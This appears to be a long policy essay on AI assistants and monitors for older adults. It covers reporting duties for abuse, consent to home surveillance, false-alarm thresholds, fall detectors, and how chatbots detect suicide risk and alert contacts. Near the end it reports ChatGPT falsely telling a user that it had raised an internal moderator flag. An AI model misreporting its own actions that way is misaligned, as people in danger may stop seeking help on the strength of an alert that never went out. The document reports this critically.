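| An employee reads Irene's account of the thefts | She has the same information as a neighbour whom Irene told | Little, if the law covers her |
| Software flags the account, but nobody opens the alert | The company built the detector and holds the evidence | No human being has formed a suspicion |
| Software stores the account without flagging it | The words are on the company's servers | The company has no more noticed them than an unopened letter |
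| Software infers abuse from shouting in the next room | A neighbour might suspect abuse from the same sound | It might be the television |

Whether an unopened alert creates a duty to report also depends on the wording of state law. South Carolina requires people outside its listed professions to report only when they have "actual knowledge", which an unopened alert is unlikely to provide. Florida's standard is "reasonable cause to suspect", which depends on the available facts as well as what anyone actually thought, so the case for a duty based on an alert is stronger there. But courts usually judge what a company knows by what its employees know, and a risk score is weaker evidence than Irene's own words. How often such alerts are wrong would also affect whether they give reasonable cause.

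Either answer would create a bad incentive. If a duty arose only when an employee read the alert, a company could avoid it by never having employees read alerts. If every alert created a duty, the company could avoid it by not building a detector, or protect itself by forwarding every alert to agencies that are already short of money. Legislatures would do better to write a rule for these products than to leave courts to extend laws written for neighbours and nurses. A sensible rule would attach any duty to a trained person's review, set a deadline for that review, and include an exception like Wisconsin's.

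A duty to report wouldn't automatically let Irene sue the company for failing to report. A California appeals court and Rhode Island's Supreme Court both rejected negligence claims that relied on a bank's failure to report suspected exploitation. The Rhode Island court did so even though that state's duty to report covers nearly everyone. Washington's Supreme Court was more willing to allow a claim in 2016, but that case involved a care home, which has a much closer relationship with the people it serves than a software company does.

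New AI laws don't fill the gap. The Legal Examiner finds that almost none of the new state laws on AI address older users or cognitive decline. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to direct users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims. It also requires annual reports to the state, but these contain no personal information about users, according to Skadden's *New California 'Companion Chatbot' Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). JD Supra's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect* notes that the law excludes some stand-alone voice assistants.

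If no duty to report applies, Irene's assistant should still help her protect her money. It could wait until Peter is out and ask whether she is afraid of him. It could explain that the bank can cancel the card and send her a new one, and offer to place the call. It could also offer to connect her to APS so she can ask what an investigation would involve before she decides. If Peter is the contact named in the app, the assistant mustn't send him any of this.

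## Monitoring in the home and who controls it

Irene's assistant knew about her son's thefts only because she mentioned them. A system can't report what it hasn't observed, so a duty to report gives the system's maker a reason to monitor more. If a state fined companies for missing abuse or serious falls, a cautious company might put microphones and motion sensors in every room. Families also create demand for more monitoring, even without a law. The monitor that Schlosser describes exists because Michael Nassirian's mother-in-law hid a fall, and it tells relatives when a parent's routine changes.

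Even a modest-sounding permission in the user's own words can have this effect. If Joan told the assistant to message Alison whenever Joan had been silent on the floor for ten minutes, it would need a sensor in the bathroom, because at present it learns about falls only when Joan describes them. The sensor would also pick up every bath and every bad night.

### Monitoring by the user and monitoring of the user

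Suppose a sensor under Joan's mattress counts how often she gets up at night. If the count goes only to Joan, she is monitoring herself, and she can show the count to her doctor, ignore it or switch the sensor off. If it goes to Alison's phone and only Alison can change the settings, Alison is monitoring Joan with the same sensor. The two arrangements differ in who sees the data, who can stop the collection, and whether Joan knows what data has been sent.

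Many products fall between these two cases. ElliQ asks its user's permission before alerting a contact, but a relative may have chosen the robot and may pay for it. Companies tend to design and market monitors for caregivers rather than for the people being monitored, according to *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2022). That gives relatives most of the control by default, so it matters how well they know what their parents want.

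### Mothers and their adult children

Adult children often know less than they think. Berridge and Wetle (2019), in *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, interviewed 18 American women who lived alone and received Meals on Wheels, which delivers food to people who have trouble leaving home. The women were 77 on average and had several chronic conditions, but the service didn't invite anyone who seemed to have dementia. Berridge and Wetle also interviewed ten of the women's adult children separately. All the participants heard descriptions of location tracking, motion sensors and a camera that runs all day.

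Every mother could explain what each device would collect and who would see it, although all ten children had thought their mothers wouldn't understand the devices. Nine of the children were confident that they could persuade their mothers to agree, and one said, "I could get her to do anything I wanted." Seven didn't think it important that their mothers fully understood.

Whenever a mother and child disagreed about a device, the child favoured it. Three children were already considering a camera and said it wouldn't affect their mothers' privacy at all, but all three mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy. Another mother compared motion sensors to the Gestapo, while her daughter expected her to accept any device that put the family at ease.

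The mothers wanted to keep specific things private. One feared that a camera would catch her taking forbidden food from the fridge. Most worried about romantic relationships, which their children might think foolish or, if the partner was a woman, wrong. One woman who opposed the sensors said at the end of the interview that she was in love.

Ten families are too few to show how common such disagreements are, and none of them had lived with the devices. The mothers also chose which relative the researchers could contact, so the study probably missed families that get along less well. Living with monitors may not ease people's concerns. In an earlier study that Berridge and Wetle cite, 60% of people with monitors in their homes had concerns about privacy or security, and those concerns grew over a year.

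Some children put their parents' wishes first. In *Distance caregiving using smart home technologies*, a study of people with older parents and no siblings, many participants thought a parent's wishes should outweigh even health. One said that constant monitoring would be like living in a boarding school, but another saw no need to protect privacy between relatives. Berridge (2019) found that families from different cultures responded differently to the same monitoring system.

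### Which devices people accept

In June 2020, Berridge, Zhou and colleagues put similar questions to a much larger group, 825 members of an online research panel in the United States, 496 of whom were over 64. Respondents said how comfortable they would be if the person who mainly supports them used each of three technologies. The table compares their answers with those from the interviews.

| Type of monitoring | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it | Survey respondents comfortable with it |
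|---|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 71% (while driving) |
| Motion sensors | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 | Not asked |
| All-day camera | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Not asked |
| Sound recording to detect changes in brain health | Not asked | Not asked | 58% |
| Video-calling robot that the supporter steers around the home | Not asked | Not asked | 62% in normal times, 73% during the pandemic |

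The survey probably overstates how comfortable older Americans in general would be, because nearly all the respondents were white, three-quarters had a degree, and most were very confident with computers. Women were less comfortable than men with sound recording. People who lived alone were also less comfortable with it, at least before the researchers adjusted for other differences. This may make it harder for companies to sell microphones to older people who live alone, most of whom are women.

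Older people object to monitoring more often when researchers let them talk at length. *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments* (Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 interview and focus group studies. Control and surveillance came up in 19 of them. Participants saw the effects as mostly negative in 16 of those, mixed in two and positive in one. One person said monitoring would make her feel like "a puppet on a string", and another said it would recall life in East Germany. But a participant who wore a wrist monitor and spent much of the day alone said it made her feel safe.

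These are counts of studies, not people, and someone who doesn't mind a sensor may never bring up surveillance. That may help explain why another review found less worry. *Mapping ethical issues in the use of smart home health technologies* (Felber, Tian and colleagues, 2023) covered 156 papers on smart homes, 55 of which didn't mention ethics. In some of the others, older people cared less about privacy than about cost and ease of use. Fasoli and colleagues searched for studies in March 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so their review also has little on assistants that can hold a conversation.

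### What people will let an assistant pass on

A voice assistant can learn things that no motion sensor would detect, because people tell it about themselves. Viranda, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants*, tested an assistant called ARC, which leads older people through conversations about memory, mood, exercise and social life. Eighty people aged 65 to 80 completed the three-day study. They rated how comfortable they would be with different uses of seven kinds of data, from 1 (very uncomfortable) to 7 (very comfortable).

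Participants were most comfortable with ARC using the data to personalise its help, which they rated 5.50 on average. They rated sharing the data with clinicians 5.28 and sharing it with care partners, such as a relative or home aide, 5.05. The type of data made a bigger difference than who received it. Across the three recipients, basic personal details averaged 5.89, voice recordings 4.90, and memories shared in conversations about their past 4.59.

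Joan's willingness to tell her assistant something she hides from her daughter therefore isn't unusual. But the gap between ARC and care partners is less than half a point, and the order of the questions may have contributed to it. Participants rated sharing with people on the second day and use by ARC on the third, when they knew ARC better. The sharing was also hypothetical, since only the research team could see the data. Most participants had used AI chatbots before, and nobody rated a report sent against their wishes.

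Viranda and colleagues conclude that a care assistant AI needs separate permissions for its own use of data, sharing with clinicians and sharing with care partners, and that users should be able to change them. A user might let the assistant use her sleep data but leave it out of summaries for her son. A single "share my data" switch would force her to choose between useful help and privacy from him.

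### Cameras in care homes

Residents of care homes are less keen on cameras than their relatives are. In a 2014 survey by the British care home company HC-One, 87% of relatives, 63% of staff and 47% of residents supported visible cameras. *Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* (Mulvenna, Hutton and colleagues, 2017) cites that survey and reports on the researchers' own workshops in Northern Ireland about cameras in the homes of people with dementia. After watching a film illustrating the idea, participants mostly supported the cameras, with reservations about privacy. But 22 of the 24 were caregivers and only two had dementia, so the workshops reveal very little about the views of the people who would be on camera.

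Cameras and sensors may also distract from the causes of poor care. *Algorithmic harms and digital ageism in the use of surveillance technologies* (Berridge and Grigorovich, 2022) argues that nursing homes adopt them in response to staff shortages while the shortages continue. An alert that a resident has stayed too long in one place helps only if someone is free to go to her. The paper does not test its argument, and it acknowledges that nobody has a clear picture of how nursing homes use these systems. A camera might still expose an abusive carer whom no colleague would report.

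### An always-on microphone

Rowlands (2026), in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching*, quotes the account of Steven Blum, the writer who monitors his father through Sensi. Blum at first defended his father's independence. When the family started to worry about falls in 2024, he told a friend that his father "should live however he wants", and she replied that she would like "the right to fall down" when she was old. His father stayed in the house, which Blum describes as a shrine to his late mother, but the microphone was always on.

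Blum sought his father's consent, but he asks in his article whether a man of 86 can truly grasp what he is agreeing to. Age alone is a poor reason to doubt it. Berridge and Wetle interviewed women as old as 95, and all of them understood the devices. But an always-on microphone is harder to understand than a motion sensor. A man may know that it records him without realising that software will search his coughs for signs of illness, or that an employee of a care agency may read what he said to a friend. He would understand what he was agreeing to much better from hearing a day of his own recordings and learning who would receive each clip than from a consent form.

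Sensi publishes comments from relatives who credit the device with detecting a urinary infection and a medication error. Catching such problems could well prevent serious illness. But the company chose which comments to publish, and the comments don't show how often the device misses a problem or raises a false alarm.

### Does monitoring keep people at home?

Sensi also says on its website that users say they would have to leave their homes without it. If so, the microphone might take away some of their privacy but leave them much freer than they would be in a nursing home. Participants in many of the studies Fasoli and colleagues reviewed hoped monitoring would help them stay in their homes and neighbourhoods. George Demiris, who leads a research programme on technology for ageing at the University of Pennsylvania, told Scientific American in *How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform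 care for people with dementia* that such technology could promote independence as people decline.

The ATTILA trial in England tested whether monitoring delays a move into care. Gathercole and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 495 people with dementia to either a full package of assistive technology and telecare or a basic one, with devices such as smoke detectors and pendant alarms. Over two years, they found no significant difference in how long the two groups lived at home. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, and today's AI monitors may work better than the equipment it tested, but their makers haven't yet shown that the monitors keep people at home longer.

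Blum also points to studies in which people who moved into nursing homes declined faster mentally. These studies only weakly support monitoring, because people often move when they are already declining. Even if nursing homes do cause harm, a monitor prevents that harm only if it prevents the move.

The evidence that monitoring restricts people is also limited, but some of it comes from real use. Berridge, Zhou and colleagues cite a study that followed people with dementia and their carers. After installing sensors and fall detectors, some carers restricted the person's movements, took away privileges and visited less. The study shows that monitoring can have these effects but not how often it does.

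Many older people expect such restrictions. In *Engaging Older Adults to Guide the Development of Passive Home Health Monitoring*, participants feared that children who knew too much would "have the talk with them" about leaving home. They thought a device that relatives buy to keep a parent at home could provide the evidence for moving her out. Joan hides her fall because she has the same fear. Berridge (2021) adds that insurers could use records of risky behaviour or missed medicines to raise premiums or refuse cover, and that people may change their behaviour to meet the expectations of whoever is watching.

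Monitoring can leave a family with less information than they think they have, because some users secretly turn devices off. A participant in *Long-Term Adoption or Abandonment of Smart Technology*, a study of older people in China, did this with a voice-triggered alarm when guests came, because it sometimes went off at random and might frighten the guests. The participant eventually stopped using the alarm.

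Monitoring can also increase a person's freedom in one way and reduce it in another. Some of the mothers Berridge and Wetle interviewed thought location tracking would let them go out more confidently in neighbourhoods they considered dangerous, but they disliked the idea of their children knowing where they were. A tracker that sent a woman's location only when she pressed a button would give her most of that confidence without the constant watching, though it would fail if she fell and couldn't reach the button.

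The claim about freedom is most convincing for someone who would otherwise have to move soon and who agrees that the monitor is better. A man whose family can no longer cope with his wandering might reasonably accept a door sensor to stay in his own bed. But Joan already lives at home without a monitor, so if Alison installed one, Joan would lose privacy and might gain only a faster response to a bad fall. That faster response could still be worth having, but comparing the monitor with a nursing home would make the monitor look better than it is.

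### Visitors and paid carers

A monitor in Joan's living room would also record people who never agreed to it. An aide might phone her own doctor during a break, or a neighbour might mention that his marriage is in trouble. Participants in the passive monitoring study didn't want sensors to collect data on grandchildren or house guests. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care*, a man whose father has mild cognitive impairment said that a camera meant to stop his father from getting lost also filmed the rest of the family in the living room.

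Felber and colleagues found that paid carers worried about monitors recording their work. An agency could use the recordings to protect a client from abuse, but also to time an aide's breaks or discipline her for sitting down to chat, which may be the best part of the client's day. Aides who know someone may review every sentence could become more careful and less friendly. Berridge and Grigorovich point out that women from immigrant and racially marginalised groups do most of this work in North American nursing homes, often for low pay and without a union, so many have little power to object.

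The law protects bystanders unevenly. US federal law generally forbids secretly recording a private conversation unless at least one person in it has agreed, and some states, including California, require everyone's agreement. In many states, Joan's consent might cover her own chats with the aide, but it probably wouldn't cover a call the aide made from the kitchen while Joan was asleep.

Recording nothing while visitors are present would protect their privacy, but it would also protect a visitor who steals from the user or hits her. Peter, for example, would certainly like Irene's assistant to stop listening whenever he is in the room. Limiting what the device keeps would be better. It could process sound without storing it, save a clip only after a cry for help or another trigger the user has chosen, and show a light whenever it is saving one. The agency should tell aides about the device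 before they accept the job and rule out using it to check how fast they work. If a family suspects abuse, a temporary camera might be justified, but the user should agree to it if she can.

### Consent as dementia progresses

A person's agreement to a monitor may mean less as she forgets it is there. Relatives often avoid discussing monitoring with a person who has dementia. Berridge (2024) reports that they find the conversation difficult, especially when they expect disagreement. One relative said, "I would love it and my mom would hate it."

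Waiting makes the problem worse, because the person may lose the ability to decide before anyone asks her. While she can still decide, she could say which devices her family may add later, in which rooms and for what reasons. Ruth, the former vegetarian, might accept a front-door sensor if she started going out at night, but refuse any camera in her bedroom.

Felber and colleagues found disagreement over whether cognitive impairment justifies more intrusive monitoring. Impairment can justify monitoring for a specific danger that the person can no longer manage, but it doesn't make their body or conversations less private. In the *Dilemmas* study, a son had put a camera in his mother's room to check on her condition, then felt uneasy watching her change clothes. A sensor that detected only whether she had left her bed might have met his need without showing her on video.

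A later objection should also count. Minnesota's 2019 law on electronic monitoring in care facilities is a good model. If a resident can't understand the decision, a representative may agree to a camera only if she hasn't objected. The representative must first ask her and explain that she can refuse. A resident can also set conditions, such as turning the camera off while she dresses, and anyone who shares her room has to agree. No such rule covers private homes, but a woman who keeps hanging a tea towel over the camera in her house may be refusing it as clearly as she can.

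### Pausing, choosing recipients and seeing what was sent

Researchers know much more about which controls people want than about whether the controls work. The 825 people in the survey rated five options:

| Control | Respondents who rated it very or extremely important |
|---|---|
| Pausing a device for privacy | 94% |
| Deciding when a video-calling robot turns on | 88% |
| Trying a device before deciding to keep it | 84% |
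| Getting occasional reminders of what it collects | 76% |
| Having the supporter ask whether they have changed their mind | 67% |

People with memory problems didn't differ significantly from the rest in how they rated these options. That is a reason to keep the controls after a diagnosis, though people with severe impairment couldn't have completed the survey. Respondents also didn't have to weigh a pause against the chance of falling during it, and none of them tried the controls at home.

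Pausing the monitor can itself reveal something Joan wants to keep private. If Alison's app shows that the monitor was off from nine until midnight on Saturday, she may well ask who was there. Joan could avoid this by setting the same private hours every day, or the app could leave out pauses, as long as Alison knew that it did. A pause should end automatically after a period Joan chooses, in case she forgets to turn the monitor back on. She should still be able to call for help by voice or pendant during a pause.

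Viranda and colleagues recommend separate permissions for each kind of information, but haven't tested them. Joan might send her blood pressure readings to her doctor, have the assistant alert Alison only if Joan is on the floor and not answering, and send recordings to nobody.

A plain record of what the assistant has sent, such as "On Tuesday I told your doctor that you slept badly", would let Joan notice a permission she had forgotten or misunderstood. Showing her the message before it goes out would be better whenever there is time, since nobody can take it back once it is sent. But the record could put Irene in danger. If she had asked her assistant to contact the bank about the missing money, Peter might find out by picking up her tablet. She should be able to hide or delete entries, and the assistant should never read them aloud while someone else is in the room.

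A trial could give half its households these controls and the other half a standard monitor. It would need to measure how often people paused the monitoring, how long they lay on the floor after falls, and how many had unplugged the device a year later.

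## False alarms, missed harms and the threshold for acting

Even a monitor that Joan chose and controls will sometimes be wrong about her. A false alarm is an override or report when there was no harm to prevent, such as a message to Alison when Joan is only sitting on the bathroom floor to sort out a cupboard. A missed harm is one that the system could have detected but did not act on, such as a fall it mistook for a dropped laundry basket. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, so they have to decide how strong the evidence should be before a system acts.

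### The threshold formula

Suppose the probability that a user is in danger is p. If the assistant acts and she is in danger, she gains a benefit B, which is how much better off she is than if it had done nothing. If it acts and she is safe, she bears a cost C. The expected gain from acting is:

pB − (1 − p)C

Acting is worthwhile when this is greater than zero, which means that pB must be greater than C − pC. Moving the terms that contain p to one side gives the rule:

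p > C / (C + B)

The doctors Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a version of this rule in 1975 for deciding whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm a false alarm does to the good a correct alert does. If a correct alert does nine times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 10%. If the good and the harm are equal, it is 50%.

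B has to include any harm that a correct report does to the user. If Joan really has fallen but Alison responds by putting the house up for sale, Joan might have been better off if nobody had told Alison. B would then be negative, and no probability would be high enough to justify the message.

Each response has its own threshold. The values in this table are invented and use a scale where 1 is the annoyance of being asked an unnecessary question.

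| Response | Cost of a false alarm (C) | Benefit if correct (B) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the user if she is all right | 1 | 49 | 2% |
| Message a trusted contact | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Call an ambulance | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Report to Adult Protective Services | 90 | 60 | 60% |

Asking has a low threshold because a needless question takes only a few seconds. Reporting to an authority has a high threshold because a mistaken report can bring an investigator to the door and an accusation against a relative, and a correct one may achieve little if help comes late or the user turns it down. Other people would choose different numbers, but almost all would still put asking first. The threshold also depends on the danger. If a user has chest pain and can't stand, the benefit of an ambulance might be 1,000 on this scale, and the threshold for calling one would fall below 5%.

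The formula is limited because it allows a large enough benefit to outweigh the harm of going against a user's wishes, whereas opponents of hard paternalism argue that a capable person should make her own informed decisions about her own risks. It works best when the user agreed to the alert in advance, can't answer, or may lack capacity. A user setting up her own alerts can also choose the numbers. Someone who dreads lying on the floor more than a fuss should have a lower threshold than Joan.

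### Why most alerts can be wrong

A hypothetical service has 10,000 users, of whom 1% are in danger this month. Its software detects 80% of those in danger and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

| | In danger | Not in danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alerts, or 13.9%, are correct. This share, called the positive predictive value, is low because safe users outnumber endangered ones by 99 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. If only 0.1% of users were in danger, less than 2% of the same software's alerts would be correct.

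Whether the service should send these alerts depends on the harm of a false alert (C) and the benefit of a correct one (B). With C = 1 and B = 9, the threshold for acting is 10%, and the alerts exceed it because about 14% of them are correct. The 80 correct alerts bring 720 units of benefit and the 495 false ones do 495 units of harm, for a net gain of 225.

If reports prevent only half the harm, B falls to 4.5, the threshold rises to 18.2%, and acting produces a net loss of 135, even though the software is just as accurate as before. To make the alerts worthwhile again, its developers would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 3.6%. A company therefore can't justify an alert by its accuracy alone. It also needs to know what happens after someone receives the alert, and the evidence on that is limited for reports of elder abuse.

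Asking users first can change the result more than better software would. Suppose the assistant questions all 575 flagged users. Three-quarters of those in danger ask for help or don't answer, and nine in ten of those who are safe say convincingly that they are fine. That leaves 60 people in danger and about 50 who are safe, so a message to a trusted contact would now be right about 55% of the time. But the other 20 people in danger say they are fine and get no further help. Some of them will have understood the danger and decided to live with it. Others may be answering with an abusive son in the room.

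### A year of daily checks

A monitor that runs all day has many chances to be wrong. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of raising a false alarm on any given day. If the days are independent, the chance of a whole year without a false alarm is 0.999^365, or about 69%. The user has about a 31% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, and about a two in three chance over three years.

A user's false alarms probably aren't independent from one day to the next. A man who drops heavily into his armchair will do it again tomorrow, and may set off his fall detector each time. Fewer than 31% of users would then have a false alarm in a year, but some of them would have dozens. The total would still be about ten false alarms a day for every 10,000 users. A company could easily handle that many if the assistant responded to each one by asking the user a question, but not if it sent an ambulance each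 time.

### What the errors cost and who pays

| Error and its cost | Who bears most of it | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm: the user stops confiding or unplugs the device | The user, who is then alone with the next emergency | Reasons people give in interviews, but not how many stop |
| False alarm: police or an ambulance crew at the door | The user, and whoever needed that crew | False burglar alarms, but not visits that care assistants cause |
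| False alarm: an unwanted move into care | The user | How many people move after a report, but not how many move because of it |
| False alarm: wasted time and slower responses | Relatives, staff and other users | Response times in hospitals |
| Missed harm: hours on the floor | The user | How often it happens and how people fare afterwards |
| Missed harm: abuse or theft that continues | The user | How common abuse is, but not how much of it an alert would stop |
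| Missed harm: death | The user and those close to her | Deaths, but rarely how many an alert would have prevented |

The best evidence on missed harms is about how long people lie on the floor before they get help. Jane Fleming and Carol Brayne (2008) followed 110 people aged over 90 for a year. Of the 66 who fell, 20 lay on the floor for an hour or more. Many had call alarms, but most didn't use them when they needed them, which is a good argument for a device that detects falls by itself. Jan Gurley and colleagues (1996) studied people whom San Francisco paramedics found helpless or dead at home. Among those who had been helpless for more than 72 hours, 67% died, compared with 12% of those found within an hour. Sicker people may have been less able to call for help, which could explain part of the gap, but the gap is large enough to suggest that finding people sooner saves some of them.

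Researchers know much less about the harm from false alarms. Studies can count deaths, but when a woman stops talking to her assistant because it embarrassed her, there is no record of what she would have told it. Designers who consider only measured harms will therefore tend to set C too low, which makes the threshold too low as well.

The company that sets the threshold bears only some of the consequences of its errors. A false alarm leads to a complaint or a cancelled subscription, while a missed harm can lead to a lawsuit, such as those that accuse OpenAI of failing to warn police before the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge in Canada. Fear of lawsuits encourages companies to report too much. But human reviewers are expensive, which gives companies a reason to flag too little.

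### Fall detectors outside the laboratory

Developers often test fall detectors on young volunteers who throw themselves onto mats. Older people fall differently, and many slide off a chair or crumple slowly against a wall. Fabio Bagalà and colleagues (2012) ran 13 published detection methods on recordings of 29 real falls. On average the methods caught 57% of the falls, and the best caught 83%. The methods also produced between 3 and 85 false alarms on a day of ordinary movement from three people prone to falling.

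Lewis Lipsitz and colleagues (2016) found similar results with an automatic detector that nursing home residents wore. It caught about one in five of the falls that staff recorded, and nearly nine in ten of its alarms were false. Sensors and software have improved since then, so these figures shouldn't be applied to a 2026 device. They still show that a maker's laboratory results are a poor guide, and that buyers should ask how a product performed on real falls among people like the user.

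Many products make up for weak detection by asking the user if she is all right. After a hard fall, an Apple Watch lets the wearer say she is fine, and it calls emergency services only if she has been motionless for about a minute. Joan's ten-minute rule would work the same way. It would also spare her the worst effects of a mistake, since the assistant would raise a false alarm only if she was on the floor and didn't answer when it spoke to her. But the rule would still miss the injury if a woman fell, got up with a broken wrist and said she was fine.

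### Screening for abuse

Abuse is harder to detect than a fall because it can look like ordinary family life. In its latest statement on the subject, published in June 2025, the US Preventive Services Task Force, an expert panel that assesses preventive care, found too little evidence to weigh the benefits of screening older or vulnerable adults for abuse by caregivers against the harms. It had reached the same conclusion in 2018. The panel did not advise against screening, and its finding doesn't apply when a doctor already has a reason for concern. In the same statement, it recommended screening women of reproductive age for partner violence because it had evidence that continuing support afterwards helps them.

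In 2018 the panel found only one adequate study of a screening questionnaire's accuracy in older adults. In that study of 139 people, the questionnaire detected about 46% of those experiencing abuse and correctly cleared about 73% of the others. If 11% of older people living at home experience abuse in a year, the estimate Kohn and colleagues cite, about one in six positive results would be correct.

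A later tool for emergency departments did better. Timothy Platts-Mills and colleagues (2020) compared its results with the judgements of an expert panel. The tool identified 16 of the 17 patients (94%) whom the panel considered abused and wrongly flagged 17 of the other 108. With so few abused patients, the true detection rate could be much lower. The tool also relies on a nurse, who asks the questions in person and does a physical examination if the answers raise concern. A smart speaker can't check a user for bruises or take their son out of the room.

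An assistant that hears Irene describe her son's thefts has much better evidence than either test provides, while one that infers abuse from raised voices has much worse evidence. Both might appear as "possible abuse" on a company's dashboard, so whoever receives the alert should be able to see whether it rests on the user's own account or on an inference from raised voices.

### Language models and suicide risk

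Language models now handle the clearest cases fairly well. Ryan McBain and colleagues (2025) asked 13 clinicians to rate the risk in 30 questions about suicide, then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None directly answered any question in the highest risk category. But the models did not reliably distinguish between the middle risk levels, where a person's meaning is less obvious. The study also tested only single questions, which reveal much less about someone than weeks of conversation. In a similar finding about teenagers, Common Sense Media (2025) reported that four leading chatbots had become better at responding to explicit talk of suicide but often failed to recognise mental health conditions.

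The newest detailed results also concern teenagers. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis hotline or other professional help. After OpenAI launched a mode for teenagers in August 2026, ChatGPT failed to offer that help in more than a quarter of the cases that called for it. This figure is based on ChatGPT's replies, so it would include any cases where the model detected the danger but answered poorly.

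Earlier conversations can help an assistant recognise a crisis, since people may hint at one over several weeks. OpenAI has tested short safety summaries that carry relevant context from one chat to the next. The company reports that, with GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. It rated the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A mistake in a summary may be worse than one in a single reply, because it could affect every later conversation.

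Recognising that someone is talking about suicide is also easier than predicting what they will do. Matthew Spittal and colleagues (2025) reviewed 53 studies of machine learning programs that predict suicide and self-harm, mostly from health records. Of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide, the programs had rated more than half as low risk. Only about 6% of those rated high risk went on to die by suicide. An alert to the contact should therefore include what the user has said and avoid predicting a death.

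Even an excellent detector is hard to use on a very large number of users. OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in any given week. With 900 million users, that is about 1.35 million people, according to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). Suppose a detector caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged one in a thousand other users. It would produce almost 1.1 million correct alerts and 900,000 false ones every week. If each alert took five minutes to read, OpenAI would need more than 4,000 full-time reviewers. With the 5% false-alarm rate from the earlier example, it would need about 96,000 reviewers, and 2.3% of the alerts would be correct.

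ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature needs far fewer reviewers because it covers only adults who have named a contact. Advance permission therefore has a practical advantage as well as a moral one.

### OpenAI's reviewers and police referrals

When OpenAI's systems detect a user who is planning to harm other people, they send the conversation to a small team trained on the company's usage policies. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that these reviewers can ban accounts and can refer an imminent threat of serious physical harm to the police. Under this 2025 policy, the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. *ChatGPT's New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) reports that when a teenager's exchange is flagged, specially trained staff read it before the company alerts the parents.

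Human review should remove many false alarms, but only if the reviewers have time. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. When alerts wait in a queue, even a correct one can come too late to prevent harm, as when a reviewer reads a message on Thursday about what someone planned to do on Tuesday.

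OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026). ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September, or roughly five million for every referral. The number could be low because reviewers are careful, because real threats are rare, or because the company misses most of them. OpenAI gave no breakdown by outcome or place and no figure for an earlier quarter (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026).

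OpenAI makes far more reports when it has to recognise illegal material than when it has to predict violence. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report such material when they find it, and software can match known images against a list. Similarly, an agent can much more reliably check whether Leonard's payment is going to an account that banks have already linked to fraud than predict whether Irene's son will steal from her again.

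*Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms* (Oduro, 2026), from the research institute Data & Society, recommends that states require companies to tell the state attorney general or another responsible agency how often their systems detect a crisis, how often they raise false alarms, how often they miss crises, and how long they take to hand a case to a human. These reports would provide almost all the numbers needed for the threshold formula, but not how people fare after an alert. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering violence prevention in the second half of 2026.

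Users can also believe that an alert has gone out when it hasn't. Futurism describes a conversation in which ChatGPT told a user that it had triggered an internal flag for moderators. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said that ChatGPT couldn't do this, but was so convincing that he briefly wondered whether he was wrong. Someone lying on a bathroom floor might stop shouting for help if an assistant falsely told her that it had sent an alert, and that could be deadly. An assistant should say that it has alerted someone only after the messaging software confirms that the alert was sent.

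### Alerts that never reached parents

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, also tested whether ChatGPT's alerts reach parents. Its testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts with no history and linked each to a parent's account. They posed as four invented teenagers and talked openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. No parent account received an alert.

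In its longer tests, the institute received four alerts over several weeks. Before the teenage mode launched, one account sent 990 prompts, including 541 that psychiatrists had judged to call for crisis help. It triggered two alerts, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. A second account sent 450 prompts after the launch and also triggered two alerts, both within an hour of testing on the topic. None of the later alerts gave the time of the conversation, and ChatGPT didn't repeat them when the conversations continued.

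OpenAI disputes the test of new accounts. A spokesperson told NPR that linking takes several hours to become active and that the testers hadn't waited long enough (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026). The institute replied that several accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. OpenAI had told the institute that the wait was about three hours, but added this to a help page only after the testing. The delay probably explains some of the missing alerts, but not all of them. A family that links its accounts during a crisis also wouldn't know about the wait unless someone told them.

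The Youth AI Safety Institute concludes that alerts depend more on a build-up of worrying conversations than on how serious any one of them is. The results fit this conclusion, but four alerts from two accounts are too few to establish it. The accounts that produced alerts had also been linked for much longer than the others, and OpenAI's systems may not have classified the testers' scripts as real distress.

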